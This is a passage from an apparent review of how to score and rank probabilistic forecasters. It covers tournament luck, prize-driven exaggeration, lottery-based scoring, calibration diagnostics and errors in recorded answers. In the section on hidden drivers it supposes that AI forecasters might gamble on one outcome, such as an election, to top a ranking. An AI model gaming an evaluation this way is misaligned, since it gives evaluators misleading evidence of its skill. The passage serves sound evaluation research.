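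The most accurate contestants make nearly the same forecasts and get nearly the same score, so having fifty of them in the tournament makes it little more likely that one of them wins than having just one. The less accurate contestants err in different directions, and some happen to err toward the outcomes that occur.

Asking more questions reduces the role of luck, but slowly. For the contestant who is always 10 points off, MacKay puts the chance of beating the perfect forecaster at 16% over 100 questions and 2% over 400. In the field of 300, going from 100 questions to 400 only halves the expected number who beat the perfect forecaster, from 40 to 20, although the errors of those who do are also about half as large.

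### How far the paradox depends on the model

The result is strongest when some contestants are nearly perfect. Aldous raised the range of errors in steps, to 0.05–0.35, 0.1–0.4 and 0.15–0.45. The chance of winning soon fell with rank, though the very best contestants still won less often than one might expect. One reason for the change is that the best contestants in these fields have sizeable errors, so they also get some luck. The other is that the penalty is the square of the error, so an extra 0.1 of error adds more to the expected Brier score when the error is larger to begin with. Going from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.01, while going from 0.15 to 0.25 adds 0.04. The paradox should therefore become more of a concern as forecasters improve.

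Aldous also assumed that contestants' errors are independent, and he regards this as the model's most serious weakness. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction.

The paradox depends heavily on this assumption. In the all-50% tournament, it largely disappears if everyone errs in the same direction on each question and contestants differ only in how far. About half the time, the outcomes mostly go against the field, so everyone loses in proportion to their error and the perfect forecaster wins. When the outcomes mostly go the field's way, a small error is best, and the winner is still among the 100 most accurate in all but about 2% of tournaments.

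Actual tournaments must lie somewhere in between. Aldous tried one intermediate case, in which half the contestants always overestimated and half always underestimated. A contestant near the top was likely to win when events happened about as often as their probabilities implied, but biased contestants sometimes won when events happened more or less often than that.

There is also evidence that real winners have skill. Aldous quotes a study by Mellers and colleagues of the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting programme that put each year's top performers into elite teams of "superforecasters". These forecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions for two more years, which luck alone wouldn't produce, although teamwork may have contributed. The simulation is best read as a warning that a single win is weak evidence of skill, not as an estimate of how often real tournaments pick the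 wrong person.

### What a prize for first place does to honesty

Aldous's contestants all reported what they believed, as a proper score encourages. But a contestant who wants to finish first cares about the chance of having the best score, not the expected score.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event and two forecasters, who believe its probability is 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the forecaster who believes 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports a probability above 90%, she wins if the event happens, which raises her chance of winning to 80% by her own estimate.

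In a tournament with three forecasters, an honest forecaster may have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event whose latent probability is 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice can't win even though she is exactly right. If she said 0% or 100% instead, she would win half the time.

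*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about their score should typically exaggerate their probabilities toward 0 or 1. A forecaster with well-calibrated beliefs can therefore look overconfident, and an evaluator may blame the forecaster's judgement for exaggeration that the prize caused.

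Exaggeration can sometimes help the people who use the forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues cite a later model by Lichtendahl and others in which simply averaging exaggerated forecasts gives a more accurate result than averaging honest ones. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better ways of combining forecasts beat simple averaging in practice and can make use of honest reports. Even if exaggeration does improve the combined forecast, it doesn't help an organizer who wants to know which entrant is best.

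In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) used simulations to estimate how much a skilled forecaster gains by misreporting. In a contest of five questions with numerical answers, against 30 others, a perfect forecaster who reported honestly finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. With about ten questions or more, distorting a single forecast helped much less.

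In a simulated contest of ten yes-or-no questions, five skilled contestants took whichever forecast was closest to 50% and moved it at random to 0% or 100%. They reached the top five more often than equally skilled contestants who reported honestly. Contestants with much larger errors also reached the top five more often than the honest, skilled contestants. If the latent probability is 50%, this change worsens the expected Brier score on that question by 0.25. But half the time it improves the actual score by 0.25, which is a big gain in a ten-question contest.

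### Gaming in real contests

Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, has run a contest on the American college basketball tournament since 2014. The first one drew more than 400 submissions for a $15,000 prize, according to *Building an NCAA men's basketball predictive model and quantifying its success* (2014). Entrants give a probability for every possible pairing of teams.

Andrew Landgraf, a statistician at the research organization Battelle, won Kaggle's 2017 college basketball contest against more than 440 competitors, according to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions. He then simulated the contest 10,000 times and looked for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize", meaning a top-five finish. In an interview with Kaggle reproduced in *wisdom of week 20*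 (2017), he estimated that his optimized submission had a 25% chance of a prize, compared with 15% if he had submitted his honest probabilities. Some of that gain may have come from using both of the entries Kaggle allowed in the optimized submission.

The 2017 contest had more than six entrants for every outcome, because a knockout tournament of 68 teams has only 67 games. Frongillo and colleagues describe the contest as equivalent to 2,278 yes-or-no events, which is the number of possible pairings among the teams. By 2026 the field had grown to 3,485 entries (LaRock, 2026, *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st*). A programmer who describes his method in *predicting march madness* finished in the top 10% in 2016, refined his model, and finished in the top 25% the next year. One entrant's results prove little, but they are consistent with luck playing a large part.

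Contests that accept forecasts round by round also let entrants adjust their forecasts to their place in the standings. MacKay was leading his department's World Cup contest with a few games to go, and his head of department was second. To protect his lead, MacKay replaced his own probabilities with more cautious ones. These turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' probabilities, which the head had been submitting throughout. When two entrants submit the same forecasts, the gap between them cannot change. Entrants who are behind have the opposite incentive, and may forecast 100% for a team they give a 55% chance of winning, in the hope of catching up. When the department's contest later switched to the log score, some players who gambled this way finished with an infinite penalty.

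MacKay's remedy is to collect every forecast before the first match. That prevents late hedging and gambling, but it would not have stopped Landgraf, who planned his whole submission around the other entrants. Entrants have a reason to do this as long as the prize depends on rank.

### Betting on one hidden driver

When many outcomes depend on one event, a contestant can gamble on all of them at once. Paleka and colleagues give the example of an AI system that, in September 2024, forecasts American politics and economics for 2025, where many answers depend on who wins the presidential election that November. An honest forecaster works out each probability under a Republican and a Democratic win and averages the two. But a forecaster who wants to top the ranking should pick one winner and answer every question as if that result were certain.

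They illustrate this with a hidden fair coin. If it lands heads, every later flip in a long series has a two-thirds chance of heads; if it lands tails, every later flip has a one-third chance. One forecaster always says 2/3, another always says 1/3, and an honest one says 1/2, which is correct given what anyone knows beforehand. These are their expected log scores per flip (lower is better):

| Forecast | Hidden coin lands heads | Hidden coin lands tails | Average |
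|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2/3 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Always 1/3 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Always 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A proper score guarantees the honest forecaster the best average, but whichever way the hidden coin lands, one of the gamblers has a better expected score. Adding flips makes it nearly certain that the honest forecaster comes second, because even thousands of flips depend on a single draw of the hidden coin. In Aldous's tournament, by contrast, adding questions gradually reduces the role of luck.

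Some people gamble strategically in forecasting contests. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who said he had structured his answers to "maximize my probability of winning". He also considered how many competitors were likely to make similar predictions. It is unclear whether AI systems do this, and Paleka and colleagues note that current models are not very consistent from one question to the next. But a model can benefit from a gamble without intending one. If an organizer tests many models, and some lean toward one election result and some toward the other, a model that happened to lean the right way may top the ranking.

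The proposed remedy is to test forecasters in several separate periods. Both the forecast date and the resolution date have to change between periods, so that any one election is still undecided in only one period. A gambler who guesses the outcome of a fifty-fifty driver, such as an election, in each of four periods is right every time with probability 1/16. In a field of 300 independent gamblers, about 19 would still have a perfect record, so large contests need more periods.

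### Awarding points by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no rule that picks the winner without randomness can always make an honest report strictly better than every alternative. They therefore use a lottery. For each question, a random draw gives one point to one entrant. With n entrants, each one's chance of getting the point is

(1/n) × (1 + average Brier score of the others − own Brier score).

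These chances always add up to 1. An entrant's chance is above 1/n if they do better than the others and below 1/n if they do worse. After all the questions resolve, the entrant with the most points wins.

In the example of Alice, Bob and Charlie, suppose the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.01 and 0.81, so their chances of winning are 39%, 51% and 11%. If it doesn't happen, Bob and Charlie swap chances and Alice's stays at 39%. Averaged over the two outcomes, her chance is 39% and theirs are 31% each. If she copied Bob and said 90%, her average chance would fall to 33%.

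Entrants do best by reporting honestly. They can affect only the last term in the formula, their own Brier score, and their chance of getting the point falls linearly as that score rises. An honest report has the lowest expected Brier score, so it also gives the highest chance. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) introduced the idea of paying forecasters based on how their scores compare with the average of the others. The method needs a score with an upper limit, so the log score can't be used.

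Keeping forecasters honest this way adds a lot of randomness. With n entrants, nobody's chance of winning the point for a question can exceed 2/n. Frongillo and colleagues consider one forecaster who gives 100% to events that all happen, while everyone else gives them 0%. With 100 entrants, the perfect forecaster has a 2% chance of winning each point, and each of the others has just under 1%. After 100 questions, the perfect forecaster can expect two points, but there is a better than 80% chance that at least one of the other 99 has four or more. Ordinary scoring would identify the perfect forecaster after one question.

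Frongillo and colleagues show that, in general, the number of questions the lottery needs is roughly proportional to n log n, where n is the number of entrants. They propose instead picking the winner in a single draw after all the questions resolve. An entrant's chance of winning rises exponentially with their total score, but gently enough that no single forecast changes it much. Forecasters then have no reason to report forecasts far from their beliefs, and the number of questions needed grows only with log n.

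With 100 entrants, by their formulas, a 95% chance of picking someone within 0.1 of the best expected Brier score requires at most about 440,000 questions with the point lottery and 170,000 with the alternative. With 3,485 entrants, the point lottery's upper bound is about 49 times as large, while the alternative's is only 1.4 times as large. These are worst-case guarantees, and far fewer questions may be enough in practice. But 0.1 is a very loose target, because the gaps that matter are often 0.01 or less.

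The point lottery also no longer guarantees that honest forecasting is the best strategy when outcomes are correlated. Witkowski and colleagues have a version that keeps this guarantee by running the draw for one randomly chosen question and giving the winner the whole prize. But with n forecasters, even a perfect one then has at most a 2/n chance of winning, which is less than 1% in a field of 300. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) extended the single-draw alternative to cases where each outcome depends strongly on only a few others, such as local elections grouped by state. If one factor affects every outcome, no method can reliably find the best forecaster.

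A lottery is therefore useful mainly when an organizer must award a single prize and cares more about getting honest forecasts than about picking the best forecaster. An evaluator comparing AI systems for their own use doesn't need a lottery, because they don't have to offer a prize.

### Other repairs

Sempere and Lawsen also suggest a lottery in which the number of tickets an entrant gets depends on their score, but they note that the formula is hard to choose. If a much better forecast earns only a few more tickets, entrants have little reason to work hard, but if it earns a great many more, they again have an incentive to gamble.

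One recommendation is to make everyone forecast every question, because entrants can otherwise improve their average by avoiding hard ones. Someone whose average Brier score is 0.16 has an incentive to skip any question with a latent probability between 20% and 80%. Even if they know that probability exactly, their expected score on the question would be worse than 0.16. A milder version lets entrants skip questions but fills each gap with the crowd's median forecast.

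Sempere and Lawsen also propose a fix for scoring forecasts that entrants can update. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in the next two weeks and can't happen after that, but the question stays open for a year unless the event happens. If it happens, the forecasts from those two weeks determine the whole score. If it doesn't, they count for only 2/52 of it. Sempere and Lawsen calculate that the best initial forecast is 74%, even though the forecaster believes the probability is 10%. Weighting the score by the question's planned duration makes it proper again.

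Sempere and Lawsen warn that entrants who want a reputation, not just money, can enter many contests and publicize only their good results. They suggest keeping winners anonymous, but that is unlikely to appeal to companies that enter AI systems to advertise them. An organizer can instead list all entrants in advance and publish every result, which at least prevents entrants from hiding failures.

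### Working rules for an organizer

Organizers should collect all forecasts before the first question resolves. If the contest has to run for months, they should fix the forecast dates and withhold standings until the end, so that nobody knows whether to hedge or gamble.

Prize money is best paid in proportion to the score. The lottery formula also works here, with each entrant's average chance as their share of the fund. This fixes the total payout and keeps honest forecasting optimal, but the incentive is tiny. With $15,000 and 300 entrants, the average payment is $50, and a forecaster who is always exactly right expects only 50 cents more than one who is always 10 points off. A large first prize attracts far more attention, but it is also likely to lead some entrants to exaggerate their forecasts.

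Organizers can retest the leaders on fresh questions from a different period and judge them only by the new scores. In the all-50% tournament, a winner with an error of 0.12 might score 23.5 the first time but would expect 26.4 on a new set, while the perfect forecaster would score 25.0 again. The retest has to include more than the top few, because the perfect forecaster would have finished around 40th. A final for the top ten would leave that forecaster out, but one for the top 75 would almost certainly include them.

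Finally, the organizer should publish the probability that each entrant is the best, along with the ranking. This is simple for two entrants. MacKay's winning margin was only about a fifth of its standard deviation, so there is roughly a 58% chance that he was better than the runner-up, if neither was the favourite beforehand. His chance of being the best in the whole field was lower. For a large field, the organizer can estimate from the data how much skill varies between entrants, pull each score toward the average accordingly, and simulate plausible skill levels many times to see how often each entrant comes first. Resampling the questions and counting wins is easier, but it treats the leader's luck as skill and so overstates the leader's chance of being the best.

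## Judging calibration from few outcomes

A total score does not show what a forecaster is doing wrong, so evaluators also check calibration. This takes a lot of data, because a few hundred questions spread over the probability scale may leave only a few dozen at each level.

### The reliability diagram

Evaluators usually judge calibration with a *reliability diagram*. They sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plot one point for each bin. The horizontal position is the average forecast in the bin, and the vertical position is the share of those events that happened. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. If events given 90% happen 75% of the time and events given 10% happen 25% of the time, the forecaster is overconfident.

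A reliability diagram can depend heavily on the choice of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins and got three very different diagrams. In their alternative, called CORP, the data determine the bins, so an evaluator can't choose bins that make a favoured system look good. CORP assumes that events with higher forecasts happen at least as often as events with lower ones. Wherever the observed frequencies fall as the forecasts rise, an algorithm merges neighbouring groups until the frequencies no longer fall.

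### Murphy's split of the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the average Brier score into three parts that correspond to features of the reliability diagram. Suppose there are N forecasts in bins, and bin k has n_k forecasts of f_k, of which a share o_k came true. Write ō for the share of all N events that happened. Then

Brier score = ō(1 − ō) − (1/N) Σ n_k(o_k − ō)² + (1/N) Σ n_k(f_k − o_k)².

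The first term is the *uncertainty*, which is the score of a forecaster who gives every event the probability ō. The second is the *resolution*, which measures discrimination and is large when events happen much more often in some bins than in others. The third is the *reliability*, which is the average squared distance of the points from the diagonal, so a high value is bad despite the name.

Suppose a forecaster gives a rate cut an 80% chance at each of 50 central bank meetings and a 20% chance at each of another 50. The bank cuts at 35 of the first 50 meetings and 15 of the other 50. The uncertainty is 0.25, the resolution is 0.04 and the reliability is 0.01, so the Brier score is 0.25 − 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.22. If the forecaster had said 70% and 30% instead, the score would have been 0.21.

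Murphy's uncertainty includes both the irreducible chance p(1 − p) and variation that a good forecaster can predict. In Aldous's tournament of 100 questions, with latent probabilities from 5% to 95%, the uncertainty is about 0.25, but a perfect forecaster's expected score is 0.1675. The difference is the perfect forecaster's resolution.

The split is exact only when all the forecasts in a bin are equal. Dimitriadis and colleagues have a version that is always exact, and they applied it to the rain forecasts from Niamey. The European weather centre's forecasts, which combine 52 runs of a physical model, had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from forecasting the season's actual frequency of rain every day. Their discrimination, or ability to separate wetter days from drier ones, improved the score by 0.044, but miscalibration worsened it by 0.066. A simple statistical model scored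 0.206.

### How chance imitates miscalibration

Some of that 0.066 must be due to chance, since there were only 86 days. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's points will miss the diagonal. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives 70% to ten independent events. Exactly seven will happen only 27% of the time. The observed frequency misses 70% by about 11 percentage points on average, and by 20 points or more 30% of the time.

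The expected squared difference between this forecaster's forecast and the observed frequency is 0.7 × 0.3/10 = 0.021, so the reliability term averages 0.021 when it should be zero. In general, chance adds π(1 − π)/N to the reliability term for each bin, where π is the true frequency in that bin and N is the total number of forecasts. Using more bins therefore makes a forecaster look worse calibrated.

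In Aldous's tournament, with ten questions at each of ten levels, the perfect forecaster has an expected reliability term of 0.017. With unlimited data, a forecaster would have to be off by about 13 percentage points on every question to get the same result. The perfect forecaster's average absolute gap between forecast and observed frequency is about 10 points.

Machine-learning researchers usually report this average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin, as the *expected calibration error*. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 forecasts sorted into 15 bins each time. The measured error was consistently large, even though the true error was zero. They also found that this bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, which makes a well-calibrated model hard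 to recognise.

The bias can lead developers to the wrong decision. Roelofs and colleagues took ten image classifiers and asked which of three standard methods would best correct each one's predicted probabilities. Using the usual measure, they picked the best method for only three of the ten. They picked it for seven using an alternative that puts equal numbers of forecasts in each bin and limits the number of bins so that the observed frequency never falls as the forecast probability rises.

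### Correcting the bias and drawing the bands

Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, proposed the standard correction. It estimates the part of the reliability term that chance contributes and subtracts it. For a bin with n forecasts, the corrected squared gap is

(f − o)² − o(1 − o)/(n − 1).

If five of ten events forecast at 70% happen, the raw squared gap is 0.04 and the corrected one is 0.012. If seven happen, the corrected value is −0.023. A true squared distance can't be negative, but the correction must produce some negative values for a perfectly calibrated forecaster to average zero. The correction also adjusts the resolution and uncertainty, so the total score stays the same. Ferro and Fricker show that no method can completely remove the bias from all three parts.

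*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) applied the correction to ten years of daily forecasts of unusually warm weather in Dresden. With ten bins and more than 3,600 forecasts, the reliability term was 0.0009 before correction and 0.0004 after it, with a standard error of about 0.0005. More than half of the apparent miscalibration was bias, and the rest was too small to distinguish from zero.

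*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates calibration error without bins. It defines the error as how much the best possible adjustment of the forecasts would improve the score. The method fits an adjustment on part of the data and measures the improvement on the rest. Since a fitted adjustment can't be better than the best one, this underestimates the calibration error on average, whereas binning tends to overestimate it in small samples. Reporting both figures gives readers a rough idea of the range.

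An evaluator should also show how far chance could push each point from the diagonal. Bröcker and Smith (2006) introduced *consistency bars* for this purpose in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*. The evaluator assumes that every forecast is correct, simulates outcomes from those probabilities many times, and records the observed frequency in each bin. The bar covers, say, the middle 90% of the simulated frequencies. For ten forecasts of 70%, it runs from 50% to 90%, and for a hundred, from about 62% to 77%.

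A single point outside its bar, considered alone, is unlikely to be due to chance. But in a diagram with ten bins and 90% bars, a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect up to one point outside. A point inside its bar doesn't prove good calibration, because the bars are wide when data are scarce. Dimitriadis and colleagues extend the method to continuous bands around the diagonal, and they warn that the calculation assumes independent outcomes. If many questions share a cause, the effective sample size is smaller and the bands are too narrow.

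### When luck rewards overconfidence

Suppose the latent probability is 80% on every question. One forecaster always says 80%, and another always says 95%. The expected Brier score is 0.16 for the correct forecaster and 0.1825 for the overconfident one. Their actual scores are equal if 87.5% of the events happen, halfway between the two forecasts, and the overconfident forecaster scores better if more than that happen.

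| Questions | Chance that the 95% forecaster has the better Brier score |
|---|---|
| 20, independent | 21% |
| 100, independent | 3% |
| Any number, all settled by one hidden driver | 80% |

With 20 questions, the overconfident forecaster gets the better score if at least 18 events happen. The reliability diagram then also misleadingly makes that forecaster look better calibrated. If 18 events happen, for example, the observed frequency is 90%, which is closer to the overconfident forecaster's 95% than to the other forecaster's 80%.

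A consistency bar helps somewhat. For 20 forecasts of 95%, the 90% bar runs from 85% to 100%, and the observed frequency falls below it 59% of the time. The check therefore misses the overconfidence about two times in five, even though this forecaster puts the chance of failure at a quarter of its true value. Switching to the log score doesn't help with 20 questions. With 100 questions, it lowers the overconfident forecaster's chance of winning to about 1%, because it moves the break-even frequency to 89%.

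In the last row of the table, either all the events happen or none do, as might be the case for questions that all depend on whether one bill passes. There is an 80% chance that they all happen, and then the overconfident forecaster scores 0.0025 and the correct forecaster scores 0.04. If none happen, the scores are 0.9025 and 0.64. As with the hidden coin that affected a whole series of flips, adding questions about the bill doesn't improve the correct forecaster's chance of getting the better score.

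### Good calibration without skill

Base-rate forecasts often look well calibrated. In the conclave example from Paleka and colleagues, every cardinal gets a forecast of 1%. All the forecasts go into one bin, so they only need to match the overall frequency to be well calibrated.

Small samples give base-rate forecasters a further advantage, because chance adds to the reliability term once for every bin a forecaster uses, and they use only one. On Aldous's 100 questions, someone who always says 50% has an expected reliability term of 0.0017, a tenth of the perfect forecaster's 0.017. Ranking by raw calibration error would therefore usually put the uninformed forecaster ahead of the perfect one. Ranking by Brier score puts them in the right order, with an expected score of 0.1675 for the perfect forecaster and 0.25 for the uninformed one.

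Dawid considers a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster always says 50%, and another always correctly says 0% or 100%. On average, both give rain the right probability. *Calibeating* (2022) makes a similar comparison and reports a calibration score of zero for both forecasters, but a Brier score of 0.25 for the first and 0 for the second. In Murphy's terms, both have an uncertainty of 0.25 and a reliability of zero, but the first has a resolution of 0 and the second 0.25. Evaluators should therefore always report a measure of discrimination alongside calibration. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration.

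The Brier score can hide skill at forecasting rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about events with a base rate of 50% and 50 about events with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly but says 50% on the others averages 0.125. Another who says 5% on all the rare events but lowers the Brier score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10, which is better. On the rare events, a forecaster can gain at most 0.0475 per question over forecasting the base rate. An evaluator who cares about rare events should therefore report them separately and decide which questions count as rare before the outcomes are known.

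### Scoring only the disasters

Scoring forecasts only for disasters that happened rewards forecasters for exaggerating the risk. If a forecaster gives a disaster probability f, the Brier score when it happens is (1 − f)². The best strategy is to forecast 100% every time, since false alarms are never scored. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named this problem and showed that it can make a deliberately bad forecaster look better than a perfect one.

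Lerch and colleagues simulated a number that varies around zero, with part of the variation predictable. One forecaster sees the predictable part and gives the correct distribution. Another ignores it and always gives the long-run distribution. An "extremist" sees it too but shifts the centre of every forecast up by 2.5 times the number's long-run standard deviation. They scored the forecasters on 10,000 cases with the CRPS.

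| Forecaster | All cases | Highest 5% of outcomes only | All cases, weighted towards high values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist has by far the worst score over all cases, but the best when only the cases with the highest outcomes are scored. The same reversal occurs with the log score. Extreme outcomes are usually partly due to luck that no forecaster could have predicted. When the number turns out to be 2, the perfect forecast was centred on 0.67 on average and the extremist's on 3.17, which is slightly closer. The reversal disappears when the number is highly predictable, because a perfect forecast is then close to the outcome even in extreme cases.

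Lerch and colleagues cite the Italian seismologists who went on trial for not warning the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and an official in 2012, and the Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. A low probability may have been the best forecast available before the earthquake. To judge such forecasts, we also have to look at all the times when similar signs appeared and no large earthquake followed.

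One remedy is to group cases by forecast instead of outcome, as a reliability diagram does. Another, for forecasts of a number, is the weighted CRPS in the last column of the table. It counts only the part of each forecast that concerns high values, but it scores every case, so false alarms worsen the score. This restores the correct order, although the gap between the first two forecasters is tiny. In the first tests that Lerch and colleagues ran, weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at detecting which forecast was right. Evaluators therefore can't rely on weighting to reduce the amount of data they need.

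Scoring the "yes" and "no" cases separately doesn't solve the problem, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows. If a forecaster correctly gives 30% to many events, the forecasts look much too low among the events that happened and much too high among those that didn't.

Evaluators of AI systems can create the same bias unintentionally. Paleka and colleagues point out that news reports mostly cover things that happened, so questions written from the news after the fact include too many events that occurred. Suppose each event in a set had a 30% chance of happening, and events that happened were twice as likely to become questions as those that didn't. About 46% of the resulting questions would then resolve "yes", and a forecaster who correctly said 30% would look badly calibrated. In a simulation, evaluators can cause a similar bias by selecting questions based on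 a latent probability that the forecaster cannot see.

### Comparing a score with the one the forecaster expected

An average Brier score of 0.09 may reflect great skill or easy questions. Bosse, who ran the simulated contests described earlier, has suggested comparing a forecaster's score with the score that the forecaster's own probabilities imply. Someone who says 90% should expect a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on that question, and in general a forecast of f implies an expected score of f(1 − f). Subtracting this from the actual score gives

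(f − y)² − f(1 − f) = (2f − 1)(f − y),

which averages (2f − 1)(f − p) if the latent probability is p. The gap is positive when a forecast is too extreme and negative when it is too cautious but on the correct side of 50%. Forecasters who always say 95% when the truth is 80% expect 0.0475 and get 0.1825 on average. Those who say 60% expect 0.24 and get 0.20.

Statisticians have turned this comparison into a formal test. Spiegelhalter's z-test, which dates from 1986, adds up the gaps and divides the total by the standard deviation it would have if every forecast were correct:

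z = Σ(2f − 1)(f − y) / √[Σ(2f − 1)² f(1 − f)].

*Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) describes the test's connection with the Brier score. *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions* (2022) extends the idea to other scores and to forecasts of several numbers at once. Neither this extension, called the "entropy test", nor the original test requires bins.

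A z-test of the observed frequency against the stated probability is good at detecting general overconfidence. For the forecaster who says 95% when the truth is 80%, the test needs only about 26 independent questions for 80% power. Showing that a rival who says 80% has a better Brier score takes about 220. The z-test needs fewer because it tests the observed frequency against 95%, which is 15 points from the truth, while the two forecasters' Brier scores break even at 87.5%, only 7.5 points from the truth.

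Random errors also show up as overconfidence, because they spread the forecasts out too much. If a forecaster is 10 percentage points too high or too low at random, the average gap is 0.02, twice the excess score. A positive gap may come from exaggeration, random error or forecasts on the wrong side of 50%. Each needs a different fix, but we can't tell them apart from the gap alone.

The comparison can't measure skill. Anyone who always says 50% has a gap of zero whatever happens, and anyone who always gives the correct base rate has an average gap of zero. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. Suppose a forecaster says 90% for events with a latent probability of 80%, and 70% for an equal number with a latent probability of 90%. The expected and actual scores both average 0.15, so the gap is zero even though the forecaster ranked the events in the wrong order. With enough questions,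 a reliability diagram would reveal this.

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that when researchers deliberately distorted a calibrated model, the z-test gave weaker evidence of miscalibration than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test compares expected and observed counts within bins, so it can detect errors that cancel out in the z-test. However, its result depends on how the bins are chosen.

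A forecasting method can pass the z-test and still score worse than a constant forecast. *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* evaluated five methods of predicting whether a repeated experiment would again give a statistically significant result. On 18 economics experiments, two methods failed the z-test at the 5% level. One of the three that passed had a Brier score of 0.243, worse than the 0.238 from forecasting the actual overall success rate for every experiment.

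## Scoring when outcomes are recorded wrongly or never arrive

The scores and calibration checks described so far treat the recorded answer as correct. Sometimes it is wrong, and forecasters who were confident in the true answer then get the worst scores. Other questions get no answer, or get one too late to be useful, so evaluators need something else to score those forecasts against.

### How often the recorded answer is wrong

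*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write forecasting questions and look up the answers a few months later. It produced 1,499 questions on subjects such as court cases, hurricanes and drug approvals. An expert resolved a random 100 of them by hand and disagreed with the system on four. Two of the system's answers were reversed, one in each direction, and the other two questions should have been annulled. The researchers put the error rate at 4.9%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%. If only the two reversed answers count as errors, the same method gives about 3%, with an interval of roughly 0.6% to 7%.

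Other question sets have similar problems. Paleka and colleagues report an error rate of 1–5% for an earlier set whose answers came from an AI search tool, and they note that Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially. People also write questions that nobody can resolve. Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions, while an estimated 4% of the machine-written set need annulling.

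These errors are unevenly spread. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list by the end of the year. Answering it requires searching a database, but the agents relied on ordinary search results, which mentioned no such additions, and got it wrong. Such mistakes turn a true "yes" into a "no" more often than the reverse, and they mostly affect obscure questions.

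Asking several agents helps less than one might hope. Bosse and colleagues used three copies of an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which agreed on all but 131 questions. The two copies with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, and each disagreed with the third, which had different instructions, on about 100. Agents that share a model and a prompt evidently make some of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

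### What a recording error does to a correct forecast

Suppose the organizer records each answer the wrong way round with probability e. An event with latent probability p then goes into the records as a "yes" with probability

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p + e(1 − 2p).

When a proper score is computed from the records, a forecaster gets the best score on average by reporting this number instead of p. If p is 98% and e is 3%, the number is about 95%. A forecaster who honestly reports 98% expects a log score of 0.210 nats (the unit of the log score with natural logarithms), while one who lowers the forecast to 95% expects a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.195.

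The table gives the cost of reporting the latent probability when 3% of answers are reversed.

| Latent probability | Recorded as "yes" | Extra log score for honesty | Extra Brier score for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68.8% | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| 90% | 87.6% | 0.003 | 0.0006 |
| 98% | 95.1% | 0.015 | 0.0008 |
| 99.9% | 96.9% | 0.077 | 0.0009 |

Under the Brier score, the penalty for forecasting the latent probability never exceeds e², which is 0.0009 here, but even a penalty this small can reverse a ranking. When the latent probability is 98%, any forecast between 92.2% and 98% has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of exactly 98%. Under the log score, the penalty keeps growing as forecasts approach certainty.

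Paleka and colleagues prove a related result about forecasters who "clamp" their forecasts, replacing anything below a threshold t with t and anything above 1 − t with 1 − t. They assume latent probabilities are uniform between 0 and 1, so near-certain events are rare, and that every answer has the same chance e of being reversed. An honest forecaster then has an expected log score of 1/2 + e. The best threshold is 2e/(1 + 2e), and clamping there lowers the expected score by 2e − ln(1 + 2e). With 3% errors, the threshold is 5.7% and the improvement is 0.0017, from 0.5300 to 0.5283. Clamping only roughly approximates shading every forecast by the formula above, which would lower the score to 0.5271.

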